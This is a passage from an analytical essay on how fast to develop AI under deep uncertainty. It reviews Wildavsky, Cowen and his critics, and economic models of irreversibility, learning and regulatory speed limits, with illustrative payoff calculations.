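Aaron Wildavsky, who contrasted resilience with anticipation, turned ideas like these into a theory of safety. Four days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, he wrote to *American Scientist* to defend his claim that taking no risk is the highest risk of all. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky 1979) argued that safety comes from correcting mistakes over time. The first models of anything are rarely reliable, and people remove the faults as they gain experience. A society that allows fewer trials therefore finds and corrects fewer of its mistakes.

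He thought that demanding a guarantee against error would stop nearly everything new, and that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. Proving that no harm will occur means ruling out an endless list of hypothetical dangers. The expense of doing so also drives out small firms, leaving society dependent on a few large organisations that tend to respond to a surprise in the same way and may all be wrong at once.

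Wildavsky developed the theory in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988). The essay *Carrying the Fire* quotes his view that "we cannot tell in advance" which of many hypothesised dangers will turn out to be real. Every wrong guess takes resources that people could have used to cope with the dangers that do arrive. He drew on the ecologist C. S. Holling, who found that populations living in stable, mild conditions were less able to survive a chance climatic extreme than those used to disturbance.

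Wildavsky also argued that "richer is safer" by comparing two earthquakes. One in Los Angeles in 1971 killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua, Nicaragua, killed thousands the next year. The comparison is good evidence that wealth helps, but weaker evidence for favoring resilience over anticipation, because rich cities survive earthquakes partly by enforcing building codes, which are a form of anticipation.

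Martin Katzman of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reviewing *Searching for Safety* in the *Cato Journal*, accepted that wealth had made societies safer on average, but doubted that more wealth always does. Utah was poorer than Nevada, yet people there lived much longer. Katzman recommended anticipating the failures of familiar technologies when those failures aren't catastrophic, and building a general capacity to respond to the failures of unfamiliar ones, which are hard to anticipate. This doesn't settle the hardest case, an unfamiliar technology that might fail so badly that nobody could respond.

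Wildavsky still saw a need for some anticipation. In the 1979 letter he said that relying only on resilience would overload people's ability to respond, and that they should guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils. He would have wanted to limit nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy industry, so that a surprise could not disable the whole supply. In the book he also agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. But identifying the most dangerous evils takes some forecasting. His case for trial and error is therefore strongest where mistakes start small and people notice them, and an opponent of steering has to show that a new technology meets those conditions.

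### Policies that suit either forecast

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply much of this to AI. They expect AI to spread gradually through the economy and remain under human control, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Others expect *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people and perhaps beyond human control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will settle the disagreement, so they ask what policymakers should do while it lasts.

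Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual method of multiplying probabilities by payoffs. They argue that a probability has a good basis if it comes from many similar past events, as with car insurance, or from a precise model, as with poker. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have neither basis, and they often differ by factors of ten or more. A policy's effects are uncertain too, and it may not even be clear whether they are good or bad. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

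They recommend *robust* policies instead, which help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government would be useful whether or not AI turns out to be normal. They also want policymakers to reduce the uncertainty, for example by requiring companies to report failures and funding research on how criminals actually use AI.

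But two of their recommendations aren't robust by this standard. They would cautiously promote competition and the release of open models, which anyone can download and run, while admitting that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They also reject *nonproliferation*, the policy of limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that it would be very hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread, and would leave many people dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses. This might be right, but it depends on forecasts about training costs, enforcement and the balance between attackers and defenders.

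Narayanan and Kapoor's own forecast that AI will be normal has critics too. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still be unlike earlier technologies. The post's author still thinks some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be correct, because abnormal AI would make strong defences even more important.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan took a more qualified position in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They allowed that precaution is sometimes warranted, but said it needs stronger justification when it restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm or bypasses normal lawmaking. They also accepted that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that evaluations before release could give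 defenders time to prepare. They still prioritized resilience because open models were only months behind the best closed ones, so a restriction could gain only months.

People can distrust long-range forecasts and still want governments to act early. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI, starts from "profound uncertainty" about what advanced systems will do and concludes that governments should build the capacity to govern them now, because that will take years. People who want early action despite this uncertainty disagree about whether governments should also hold the technology back.

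### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

Tyler Cowen moves from ignorance to a recommendation more directly than any of these writers. Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the Free Press version of the essay he had published on his own blog that March, argues in roughly these steps:

1. Nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels foresaw the changes they would bring, and nobody can foresee the medium-term or long-term effects of AI.
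2. People who argue about AI's dangers at length talk themselves into an "illusion of predictability", and the longer they go on, the more pessimistic they become.
3. Every specific scenario is unlikely, including the ones in which AI destroys humanity.
4. The stability most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so keeping things as they are is not an option.
5. AI offers immense benefits, and an America that waits would let China take the lead.
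6. So people should take the plunge.

Cowen does accept some steering. He supports and has funded work on *alignment*, which means making AI systems act as people intend.

The first step is partly right, but the level of detail people need in a forecast matters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* (2023), thinks that people in 1440 could have made some very good broad predictions about printing. For fire, he suggests people could have predicted that humans would harness more of nature, multiply and come to dominate the earth. The Greeks told much the same story in the myth of Prometheus, in which the gods forbid humans to have fire. The prediction about fire is vague, but someone deciding whether to give humans fire would still have wanted to hear it.

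Cowen's use of printing as a reason for boldness also relies on hindsight. He says that anyone replaying history would choose the printing press "in a heartbeat", but if people in 1440 couldn't foresee its harms, they couldn't foresee the scientific revolution either. A belief that inventions usually do more good than harm could have justified going ahead. That belief is reasonable, but it is a forecast based on past cases, so Cowen can't use it while also holding that nobody can forecast.

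Cowen explains the second step by saying that destruction is easy to describe, whereas it is hard to say how a changed world would function. He appeals to the reader's "inner Hayekian", and Hayek's ideas do support him, because forecasters probably leave out many of the adjustments that millions of people will make. In 1900 about two in five American workers worked on farms. A forecaster who knew that machines would replace nearly all of them could easily have described mass unemployment, but could not have listed the jobs that their grandchildren would do instead.

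This is a good reason to discount gloomy forecasts, but Cowen doesn't say by how much. The argument also works best for harms that people have time to adjust to. Mowshowitz replies that worried people don't usually base their worry on how easy disaster is to describe. He thinks things have gone well so far because human intelligence shaped the world without a rival, and he expects AI to change that.

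### Starships and base rates

Scott Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten mainly addresses the third step. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody has any idea what will happen, but it would be absurd to conclude that there is nothing to worry about. He then considers three other arguments Cowen might have in mind, in search of a better one.

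The first uses a *base rate*, the frequency with which something has happened in similar cases. Perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of farming have not killed off humanity, so the base rate is about zero. But by Alexander's count, about a dozen human-like species have given rise to a more intelligent one, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor, which makes the base rate about 100%. He doesn't think this settles anything, but he says someone has to argue for one comparison over another, and Cowen hasn't. That argument would have to identify which features of past cases determined their outcomes and whether AI shares them. This requires looking at how AI works, which Cowen tells people not to get drawn into.

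The second argument relies on counting scenarios. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders who need uranium, or they might be long dead. If someone lists a hundred possibilities and the aliens kill everyone in only one, the danger seems to be 1%, and a more inventive person could lower that figure by adding harmless possibilities. Alexander objects that the possibilities on such a list need not be equally likely or equally specific.

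Even if every specific future were unlikely, Cowen's conclusion wouldn't follow. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely futures and humanity dies out in thirty of them. Each future has only a 1% chance of happening, but the chance of extinction is 30%. Mowshowitz thinks AI is like this. In his view, something smarter and faster than people that can copy itself will probably take control of the future, and his forecast doesn't depend on exactly how that happens.

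He also says that people who are really agnostic should notice how few possible arrangements of matter contain anything they value. This argument is less convincing. The future will not be a random arrangement of matter, because people will build AI systems for their own purposes. An agnostic has no more reason to assume that most futures are bad than that most are good.

Alexander's third candidate is the rule that anything without proof has a probability of zero, but people who lack proof still need a best guess. He compares the rule to doctors' claims early in the coronavirus pandemic that there was no evidence the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

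But his own advice, to give a statement a probability of 50% when totally uncertain about it, works only if people have settled how to divide up the possibilities. Someone who divides the future into "humanity survives" and "humanity dies out" gets 50% for extinction, while someone who divides it into flourishing, stagnation and extinction gets 33%. Total ignorance therefore doesn't lead to any particular number, which is the same difficulty Alexander found in counting alien scenarios.

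### What survives of Cowen's argument

The claims about stability and about China don't depend on agnosticism, so the objections to the third step don't apply to them. But both are forecasts, as is his claim that international cooperation won't happen. Someone agnostic about every specific scenario would have to doubt all three.

They may still be good forecasts, since some are short-term, the kind Cowen thinks people can make. The question is then whether they justify the plunge. Cowen imagines a critic asking whether anyone would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. Mowshowitz replies that if everybody must fly eventually, it is sensible to work on air safety and build a better plane. Even if change is certain, people may be able to affect its timing and form.

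Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI who agrees with Cowen about much of this, makes a similar objection in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*. He recalls that during the covid pandemic some people wanted to lock down indefinitely and others wanted to let the virus spread. A better policy was to develop vaccines as fast as possible and use milder precautions in the meantime. For AI, he proposes a huge effort on alignment research, with independent auditors checking powerful models before companies deploy them.

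Aschenbrenner also points out that Cowen had been agnostic about AI before. When the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky said that AI as capable as people could be coming soon, Cowen said such forecasts made his head hurt. AI then advanced quickly, and many of the people who had expected this were also worried about controlling it. Their success counts against the claim that nobody can forecast anything useful about AI. It doesn't prove them right about the danger, since predicting what a system can do is different from predicting how it will affect the world.

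The argument about China is the strongest part of Cowen's case. According to Aschenbrenner, Cowen complained that some of his critics had ignored it. Aschenbrenner himself thinks the United States must stay ahead but must also learn to control what it builds. Mowshowitz doubted that China could do more than imitate, and warned that treating a deal as impossible makes a race faster and less safe. His doubt about China's ability looks weaker now, because Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026 that adversaries, especially states, could match the most advanced systems within months.

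Mowshowitz replies better, arguing that the China argument makes estimates more necessary. He imagines, without endorsing the numbers, that humanity has a 50% chance of dying if America builds advanced AI quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it first. America might then be right to go ahead, but it would be deciding by comparing two estimated dangers. With different numbers, the same comparison could favour seeking an agreement.

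### Cluelessness about the long run

Some philosophers have a more radical version of the worry that people can't foresee the results of their choices. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, unaware that she is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman argued that an action's unforeseeable effects usually dwarf its foreseeable ones, so people who judge actions only by their total consequences have almost no idea which actions are right.

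In "Cluelessness" (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of case. In the first, which she calls *simple cluelessness*, there is no more reason to expect an act's unforeseeable effects to make history worse than better. For example, helping someone across a road may slightly delay a few drivers, which may change which children they conceive and so alter all later history. Greaves thinks people can treat such effects as cancelling out and decide based on the effects they can foresee.

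*Complex cluelessness* arises when people have reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. For example, a charity that prevents malaria saves children, but it also changes the size of the population, and there are arguments that the long-run results will be good and arguments that they will be bad. People can't assume these effects cancel, because the reasons on the two sides are different in kind and nobody knows whether they are equally strong.

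If we faced only simple cluelessness about AI's long-run effects, Cowen would have a good argument, because we could set those effects aside and weigh the near-term benefits of going ahead against any near-term harms. But slowing AI looks more like the malaria case. Delay might give researchers time to make AI safer, or it might let less careful developers catch up. Going fast might produce cures and defences sooner, or it might entrench a mistake.

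Complex cluelessness therefore weakens the case for speed as much as the case for maximal slowing, since someone who has no idea how these effects balance can't recommend either. Mowshowitz reads Cowen as relying on a general view that economic growth is the best thing people can do for a distant future they can't predict. That view would favor speed, but only if growth driven by AI will be good for people in the way that earlier growth was, which the two sides dispute.

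Cluelessness is less of a problem for people who don't try to count every consequence, however distant. A government that cares mainly about its citizens' safety over the next thirty years has a shorter forecast to make, though still a hard one. Some measures, such as developing ways to detect a failing system, look helpful under nearly every way of weighing the long-run effects.

### When the probability is a range

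People who can't settle on one probability may still be able to give a range. Suppose a society thinks the chance that a technology is dangerous is somewhere between 1% and 20% and has no reason to prefer any figure in between. Applying this to the two-column payoff table used earlier gives these expected values:

| Chance that the technology is dangerous | Fast development | Slow development |
|---|---|---|
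| 1% | 89 | 39.8 |
| 5.6% (break-even) | about 39 | about 39 |
| 20% | −120 | 36 |

The break-even point falls inside the range. Fast development is better if the true figure is near the bottom and slow development is better if it is near the top, so expected value gives no verdict. The society needs a further rule, and plausible rules disagree:

- A cautious rule compares the lowest expected value each option could have. It favours slow development, with 36 against −120.
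- A permissive rule allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the range. It allows both.
- Minimax regret favours slow development, which could fall short by 49.2, against 156 for fast development.
- A mixed rule gives some weight to the highest expected value and the rest to the lowest. It favours fast development only if the highest value gets more than about 76% of the weight.

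Whether the middle of the range favours slow or fast development depends on how it is calculated. The ordinary average of 1% and 20% is 10.5%, which favours slow development. But when estimates differ by large factors, some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two numbers. That is about 4.5%, which favours fast development. Two people could agree on every payoff and the whole range of probabilities but disagree about whether to slow the technology because they average differently.

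This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since in this example a calculation can't replace a judgment about how cautious to be. But a range of probabilities can still settle a decision if the whole range falls on one side of the break-even point. Fast development would have been better if the society had put the chance of danger between 1% and 5%, and slow development would have been better if it had put the chance between 6% and 20%.

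### Two ways of reporting doubt

Some of the disagreement comes from how people report their probabilities. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes two conventions for talking about unprecedented events. He had found that the difference between these conventions kept derailing his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who thinks advanced AI will very probably kill everyone.

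People who follow *inside view norms* report what their own model of the world implies. People who follow *Knightian norms* first adjust for the chance that their model has flaws or gaps they can't see. Someone following Knightian norms who can't imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating might still give cooperation a 10% or 30% chance, because so much about the subject is unknown.

Ngo prefers Knightian norms for subjects like the distant future, where people may be asking the wrong question. Someone two hundred years ago who wondered which science would be moving fastest in 2023 would have considered the sciences they knew, and could hardly have thought of computer science. Ngo thinks people can still judge the unseen part of the uncertainty from the kind of evidence behind a model, such as how many successful predictions it has produced.

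The two conventions produce a familiar argument. One person says that the chance of catastrophe from AI is 90%, meaning that they see very few ways for humanity to survive. The other takes this as a claim to predict the future with 90% reliability, replies that nobody can do that, and never asks for the first person's reasons. Ngo advises the first person to say "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive" instead, so that the listener can examine the claim and still doubt it as much as they like.

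A commenter on the post doubted that this would help with Cowen, who objects to the whole way of reasoning and not just to a number. Another pointed out that doubting a pessimistic model is reassuring only if there are independent reasons for optimism. Ngo accepted that there were deep philosophical disagreements, but wasn't sure how much they would matter once people discussed the details.

The payoff table gives some idea of when they would matter. Suppose a listener hears the 90% estimate but would put the danger at 1% if the speaker's model is wrong. A listener who gives the model an even chance of being right should put the danger at 45.5%, which is far above the break-even point of 5.6%, and so should favour slow development. To favour fast development, the listener would have to give the model less than about a 5% chance of being right. A listener could be that doubtful, but would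 probably need to have examined the argument first.

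## Models of when to wait and when to try

The payoff tables so far have treated speed as a choice that a society makes once, but a society can usually decide in steps and use what it learns from one step to choose the next. Economists have modelled such decisions since the 1970s. In their models, the prospect of learning can be a reason to wait or to start sooner, depending mostly on where the knowledge comes from and whether people can undo what they have started.

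### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, considered a society deciding whether to develop a piece of wild land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restated the argument as a model with two periods:

1. Developing the land now brings a known benefit in the first period.
2. In the second period the development turns out to be either valuable or harmful, and nobody knows in advance which.
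3. Nobody can restore the land once it is developed.
4. By the start of the second period, people have found out whether development is harmful.

A planner who forgets the fourth point will compare the average result of developing with the average result of preserving. This comparison leaves out an advantage of preserving the land now, since people can still develop it later if the news is good or leave it alone if the news is bad. This advantage is the option value of preserving, which environmental economists call *quasi-option value*.

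The planner can find the right choice by comparing the benefit of developing in the first period with the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful development. The gains from a valuable development in the second period don't affect the comparison, because a planner who waits will get them too.

In the same year, *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) reached a similar result by considering a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

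Under these models, an irreversible step can still be worth taking. In a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, Arrow and Fisher explained that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, and that people should still weigh the remaining benefits against the costs. The argument for waiting holds only if people can learn something while they wait.

### A two-period example

Suppose a technology has a 0.8 probability of being good, in which case it yields 10 in each of two periods. Otherwise it does irreversible harm of 100. The table shows each policy's expected value under these invented numbers.

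| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Adopt at once | −4 |
| Wait one period, if time alone reveals the truth | 8 |
| Wait one period, if only use reveals the truth | 0 |
| Run a contained trial at 5% scale, then decide | 7.4 |
| Run the same trial, if it can set off the full harm | −11.6 |

The calculations are:

- Adopting at once has a 0.8 chance of yielding 20 and a 0.2 chance of losing 100, which gives 16 − 20 = −4.
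- If time alone reveals the truth, people who wait will adopt only a good technology. They have a 0.8 chance of gaining 10 in the second period, which is worth 8.
- If only use reveals the truth, people who wait know no more in the second period than they did in the first. Adopting then would be worth 8 − 20 = −12, so they do better never to adopt, which is worth nothing.
- A trial at 5% scale yields 0.5 if the technology is good and costs 5 if it is harmful, for an average of −0.6. The trial reveals the truth, so people can expect a further 8 in the second period, for a total of 7.4.
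- If the technology is harmful and even a small trial sets off all 100 of the harm, the total is 0.4 − 20 + 8 = −11.6.

In every row, people believe the technology has a 20% chance of causing serious and permanent harm. But across the rows, waiting ranges from excellent to worthless, and trying the technology ranges from nearly as good as free information to disastrous. So people can't tell whether to wait or run a trial just from how uncertain they are.

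Even when waiting works well, the example doesn't support waiting as long as possible. If one period of waiting reveals the truth, people who wait a second period learn nothing more and lose the 8.

The best choice also depends on the probability that the technology is good. If it is 87%, adopting at once is worth 4.4, so a planner who expects to learn nothing should adopt. But if time alone will reveal the truth, waiting is worth 8.7, so the planner should wait. The prospect of learning by waiting changes the decision whenever this probability is between about 83% and 91%. Above 91%, people should adopt at once even if waiting would reveal the truth, because the benefits they would lose by waiting a period outweigh the harm they might avoid.

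A real trial of a harmful technology might set off the full harm or fail to reveal the danger. Let *m* be the chance that it does either. The trial is then worth 7.4 − 19*m*, so it is worth running only if *m* is below about 39%. The two failures are equally bad in this example, because people who miss the danger go on to adopt the technology and suffer the rest of the harm.

In the 1980s, economists were arguing about where the information comes from. A. Myrick Freeman and others had pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's conclusion fails if people can learn about a development only by undertaking some of it. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that this strengthens the case for some development. An oil company, for example, can find out whether there is oil off the California coast only by drilling exploratory wells. But they thought that learning about environmental harms rarely requires development.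 Biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without cutting the forest down.

They also pointed out that the size of the necessary trial matters. Freeman had assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. If so, people should develop as little as possible and then stop to examine the results, which is still a cautious policy. If a small trial reveals little, people may need a larger one and have to risk more to learn the same thing.

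### Why expecting to learn need not mean more caution

Arrow, Fisher and Henry considered projects whose main lasting effect is to limit what people can do later. Many dangers, by contrast, build up over time. Each year's carbon emissions add to the stock in the atmosphere, and the risk from asbestos seems to grow with the length of exposure. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked whether people should use less of such a substance now if they expect scientists to learn more about it.

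They compared two societies that face the same danger and have the same beliefs about it today. One expects new research before it has to decide how much to use in the second period, and the other doesn't. It might seem obvious that the society expecting research should use less in the meantime. But two effects work against each other:

- The *wealth effect* favours using more now. A society that will be better informed can match its later use to the danger, so it expects to be better off and has less need to hold back today.
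- The *precautionary effect* favours using less now. Future use will depend on what the research shows, so the future is less predictable before the results arrive, and people may want to protect themselves against bad news.

Which effect is larger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Let *v* be the utility people get from consumption, with first, second and third derivatives *v′*, *v″* and *v‴*. *Absolute risk aversion*, *A* = −*v″*/*v′*, measures how strongly people dislike a gamble. *Absolute prudence*, *P* = −*v‴*/*v″*, measures how strongly greater uncertainty about future income leads them to save more. Gollier and colleagues proved that better information reduces current use only if *P* is at least 2*A*.

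The condition is easier to interpret for a standard kind of utility function, in which people dislike a gamble over a given share of their consumption equally whether they are rich or poor. If γ measures this dislike, called *relative risk aversion*, and *c* is consumption, then *A* = γ/*c* and *P* = (γ + 1)/*c*. The condition becomes γ + 1 ≥ 2γ, so γ can be at most 1.

Someone with a γ of 1 is indifferent between keeping their present consumption and tossing a fair coin that will double or halve it. Anyone who would refuse that toss has a γ above 1. For a society of such people, the prospect of better information is a reason to use more of the substance now, as long as they can cut back freely later. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and note that explaining the high returns on shares would require a value of about 30.

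In their simulations, when γ is 0.5, use in the first period falls from 10 with no new information to 4 with the most informative research they considered. The prospect of learning makes no difference when γ is 1 and raises use when γ is 2.

Irreversibility is another reason for caution. If people can't remove the substance faster than it decays, they may later wish they had used less. In the simulation with a γ of 0.5, this constraint cuts use in the first period to below 2. When γ is 2, the constraint reduces use while the wealth effect increases it, and the result depends on how much people expect to learn. Precautions can also be irreversible. As the economist Charles Kolstad observed, a society that builds pollution controls and then learns that the pollution is mild can't immediately recover what it spent.

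The condition is about how much the prospect of learning changes the right level of caution. A very risk-averse society might restrict a substance severely because of what it already knows, and restrict it slightly less if it expected good research. The result does not imply that timid people should be reckless, but it does refute the common assumption that people should automatically do less now because scientists will know more later.

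### Learning that comes with time

More recent models apply these ideas to AI and similar technologies. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have widespread harmful uses (a "disaster" in the model), some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and they go on doing damage.

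In this model, people learn only from the passage of time. If a disaster is coming, it has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, so each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming. In the main numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance that one is still coming falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40.

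A planner who maximises expected output, net of damage, lets sectors adopt the technology gradually. A sector should switch once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from being unable to switch back. Adoption starts in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and typically speeds up as people become more confident in the technology. The planner is risk-neutral, so this caution comes from irreversibility, as in Arrow and Fisher's model.

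Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster can call for slower adoption. In the working-paper version of their study, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, but almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. This is partly because they assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a faster-growing technology would do more harm if it went wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more important relative to the present, so a short delay loses a smaller share of the total benefit.

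The model's result depends mostly on the assumption that damage grows as the technology becomes more capable. Acemoglu and Lensman drop this assumption in their 2024 *Online Appendix*, where the damage in each sector stays fixed. Faster growth then justifies faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. They argue that growing damage is more realistic for many of the feared dangers of AI, since disinformation or cyberattacks do more harm when the systems behind them are better. This is plausible for misuse but less clear for harms such as lost jobs, which people may become better at handling over time.

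The long delays are also partly due to the starting point. In the numerical example, the new technology is no better than the old one at first and pulls ahead by only 0.6% or 1.8% a year, so early adopters would take a risk for almost no benefit. The formula for optimal adoption implies that the first sectors should switch after about 18 years in the slower-growth case and about 9 in the faster one. However, only about the safest 7% of sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology sooner than they would the slower-growing one. The rest should wait longer. If the new technology were already much better than the old one, people would have a reason to start earlier in both cases.

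In this model, a society learns just as quickly whether every sector uses the technology or none does, and this assumption matters most for the wider dispute. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology has spread everywhere. They accept that early adoption might help people learn in practice, and suggest experiments in a few sectors as a subject for later work. They also say there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the parameter values, so the figures of 40 and 60 years are not forecasts.

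In the model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax that differs between sectors could correct this, but the government would need to know a great deal about each sector. A simpler policy is a selective delay, which bars the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and lets firms use it freely where it can do little damage.

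### Learning that comes from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), by the economist Joshua Gans, changes the assumption about learning. In his model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out after the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so a planner who adopts no AI learns nothing about its harms. Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which research finds harms at a rate that doesn't depend on adoption, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

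An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose AI yields a benefit of 10 per period but, if it is harmful, also does damage of 30 per period. The second period counts 90% as much as the first, and lab research has an 80% chance of detecting harm. A planner who will learn nothing should adopt AI if the chance of harm is below a third. The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period for an optimist, who puts that chance just below a third, and a pessimist, who puts it just above.

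| How the planner learns | Optimist (30% chance of harm) | Pessimist (35% chance of harm) |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 100% | 0% |
| From use, and adoption is reversible | 100% | 100% |
| From use, and adoption is irreversible | 59% | 46% |
| From the lab, and adoption is reversible | 100% | 0% |
| From the lab, and adoption is irreversible | 0% | 0% |

When people learn from use and can reverse their decision, the pessimist should adopt AI everywhere at once. The pessimist expects to lose 0.5 in the first period but gains information worth about 5.9, because they can stop using AI if it proves harmful. When adoption is irreversible, learning makes the optimist more cautious and the pessimist bolder, and both choose partial adoption. Wider adoption makes them more likely to discover a harm but leaves them with more harm they can't undo.

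When research can find the harms without adoption, adopting early has no value as a source of information. If adoption is also irreversible, the optimist should wait for the research results. This is Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay, and Gans accepts it under their assumptions.

Gans thinks lab learning suits physical products, such as drugs and building materials, because they behave much the same in a test as in the world. Lab learning works less well when a product's effects depend on how people respond. A social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short test but change people's behaviour once everyone uses it. Generative AI might make students lazier at first but give them better ways to learn later. Testing each student separately would miss much of this, since schools will also change how they teach and set exams.

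This is a good reason to doubt that laboratory research can replace use, but it doesn't show that we learn the most from the fastest adoption. In the model, each extra bit of adoption raises the chance of detecting harm by the same amount. If the first 5% of users would reveal most of what the rest could, a society should stop near 5% and study the results. Widespread adoption can also make some harms harder to identify, because it leaves no one unaffected to compare the users with.

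Gans's case for speed depends on the damage being proportional to adoption, so that a limited release can do only limited damage. This holds for the contained trial in the earlier example, but not for the trial that sets off the full harm. Gans says he is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks, which resemble those of earlier information technologies. His conclusion is reasonable for these harms, but it doesn't carry over to a danger that could escape from a small trial.

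He also finds that preparing for harm can reduce the need to learn. When adoption is reversible and people learn from use, money spent on cyber-security or support for displaced workers makes a mistake less serious, so discovering it early is less valuable. This resembles Wildavsky's case for resilience, except that the planner must already know roughly what kinds of harm to prepare for.

### When the developer knows more than the regulator

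The planner in these models sees the same evidence as everyone else, but in practice a company usually learns about its technology before the government does and may have reasons to keep quiet. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a developer who learns privately while advancing a technology and decides at each point whether to continue. Each advance is irreversible. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how fast, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case result across all possible learning processes.

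Under the best rule, the developer pays a fixed fee to take part and can then advance the technology without further tax until it reaches a hard limit. Below that limit, the regulator can rely on the developer to react to bad news. The developer is assumed to want at least as much development as society does whatever the evidence, so if the developer chooses to stop, society should want to stop too. A tax on each advance could distort that decision.

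The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism", when the developer is confident enough to continue but not confident enough for society to want it to. In the two-period example, a society that could still adopt the technology in the second period should adopt it in the first only if the chance that it is good exceeds 91%. A developer who received all the benefits but bore a tenth of the harm would go ahead at anything above 50%. If months without a disaster raised the developer's confidence from 60% to 80%, the developer would keep going, even though society would want to stop at every point. This is most likely when harms are rare and enormous, because each month without one is mildly reassuring. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that many rules without a hard limit, including a simple tax on each advance, can have arbitrarily bad results.

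The worst case under their rule is that nobody learns anything, so the regulator chooses the limit that would be best for the developer and society together given present beliefs. To do this, it needs an initial probability that the technology is good. The rule therefore protects a regulator that doesn't know what developers will find out, but not one that has no idea how dangerous the technology is. If the regulator learns as well, it should adjust the limit as its own beliefs change.

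*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing and learning by waiting in one model. Scaling up a technology is again irreversible. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gains.

Their main result is that an *adaptive speed limit* gives society the best worst-case guarantee, however the developer learns and whatever its exact preferences. In each period, the regulator caps the scale of the technology at the level it would choose if it were in control and had only its own information, and lets the developer go more slowly. A developer stays below the limit because it has received bad news or wants to keep the option of stopping if bad news comes, and society benefits in both cases.

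If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that is *time-consistent*, meaning that the regulator would never later have reason to replace it. Time-consistency matters because a developer who expects the rules to change may speed up or hold back to influence them.

This is the strongest formal support for pacing in these models, but it concerns the form of the rule and leaves its strictness open. The two-period example shows how much the limit can vary:

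- If time alone reveals the truth, the limit is zero in the first period. In the second it is 100% if the technology is good and zero if it isn't.
- If only use reveals the truth and trials are contained, the limit is 5% in the first period, supposing that this is the smallest informative trial. It then rises to 100% if the trial goes well.
- If only use reveals the truth and any trial could set off the full harm, the limit is zero in both periods.
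- If the technology is almost certainly good, the limit is 100% from the start.

So the theorem is compatible with both a permanent ban and no effective restraint. To choose a limit between those extremes, the regulator needs estimates of the dangers and of how people will learn about them. It also has to be able to observe how far developers have scaled the technology and to stop them, and the model assumes it can do both.

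Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a speed limit can still be best when delay does more than provide information. If researchers can make a dangerous technology safe while its scale is modest, slowing it gives them time to do so. This helps answer an objection to the simplest waiting models, that people who only wait may discover a danger but have no response except to stop.

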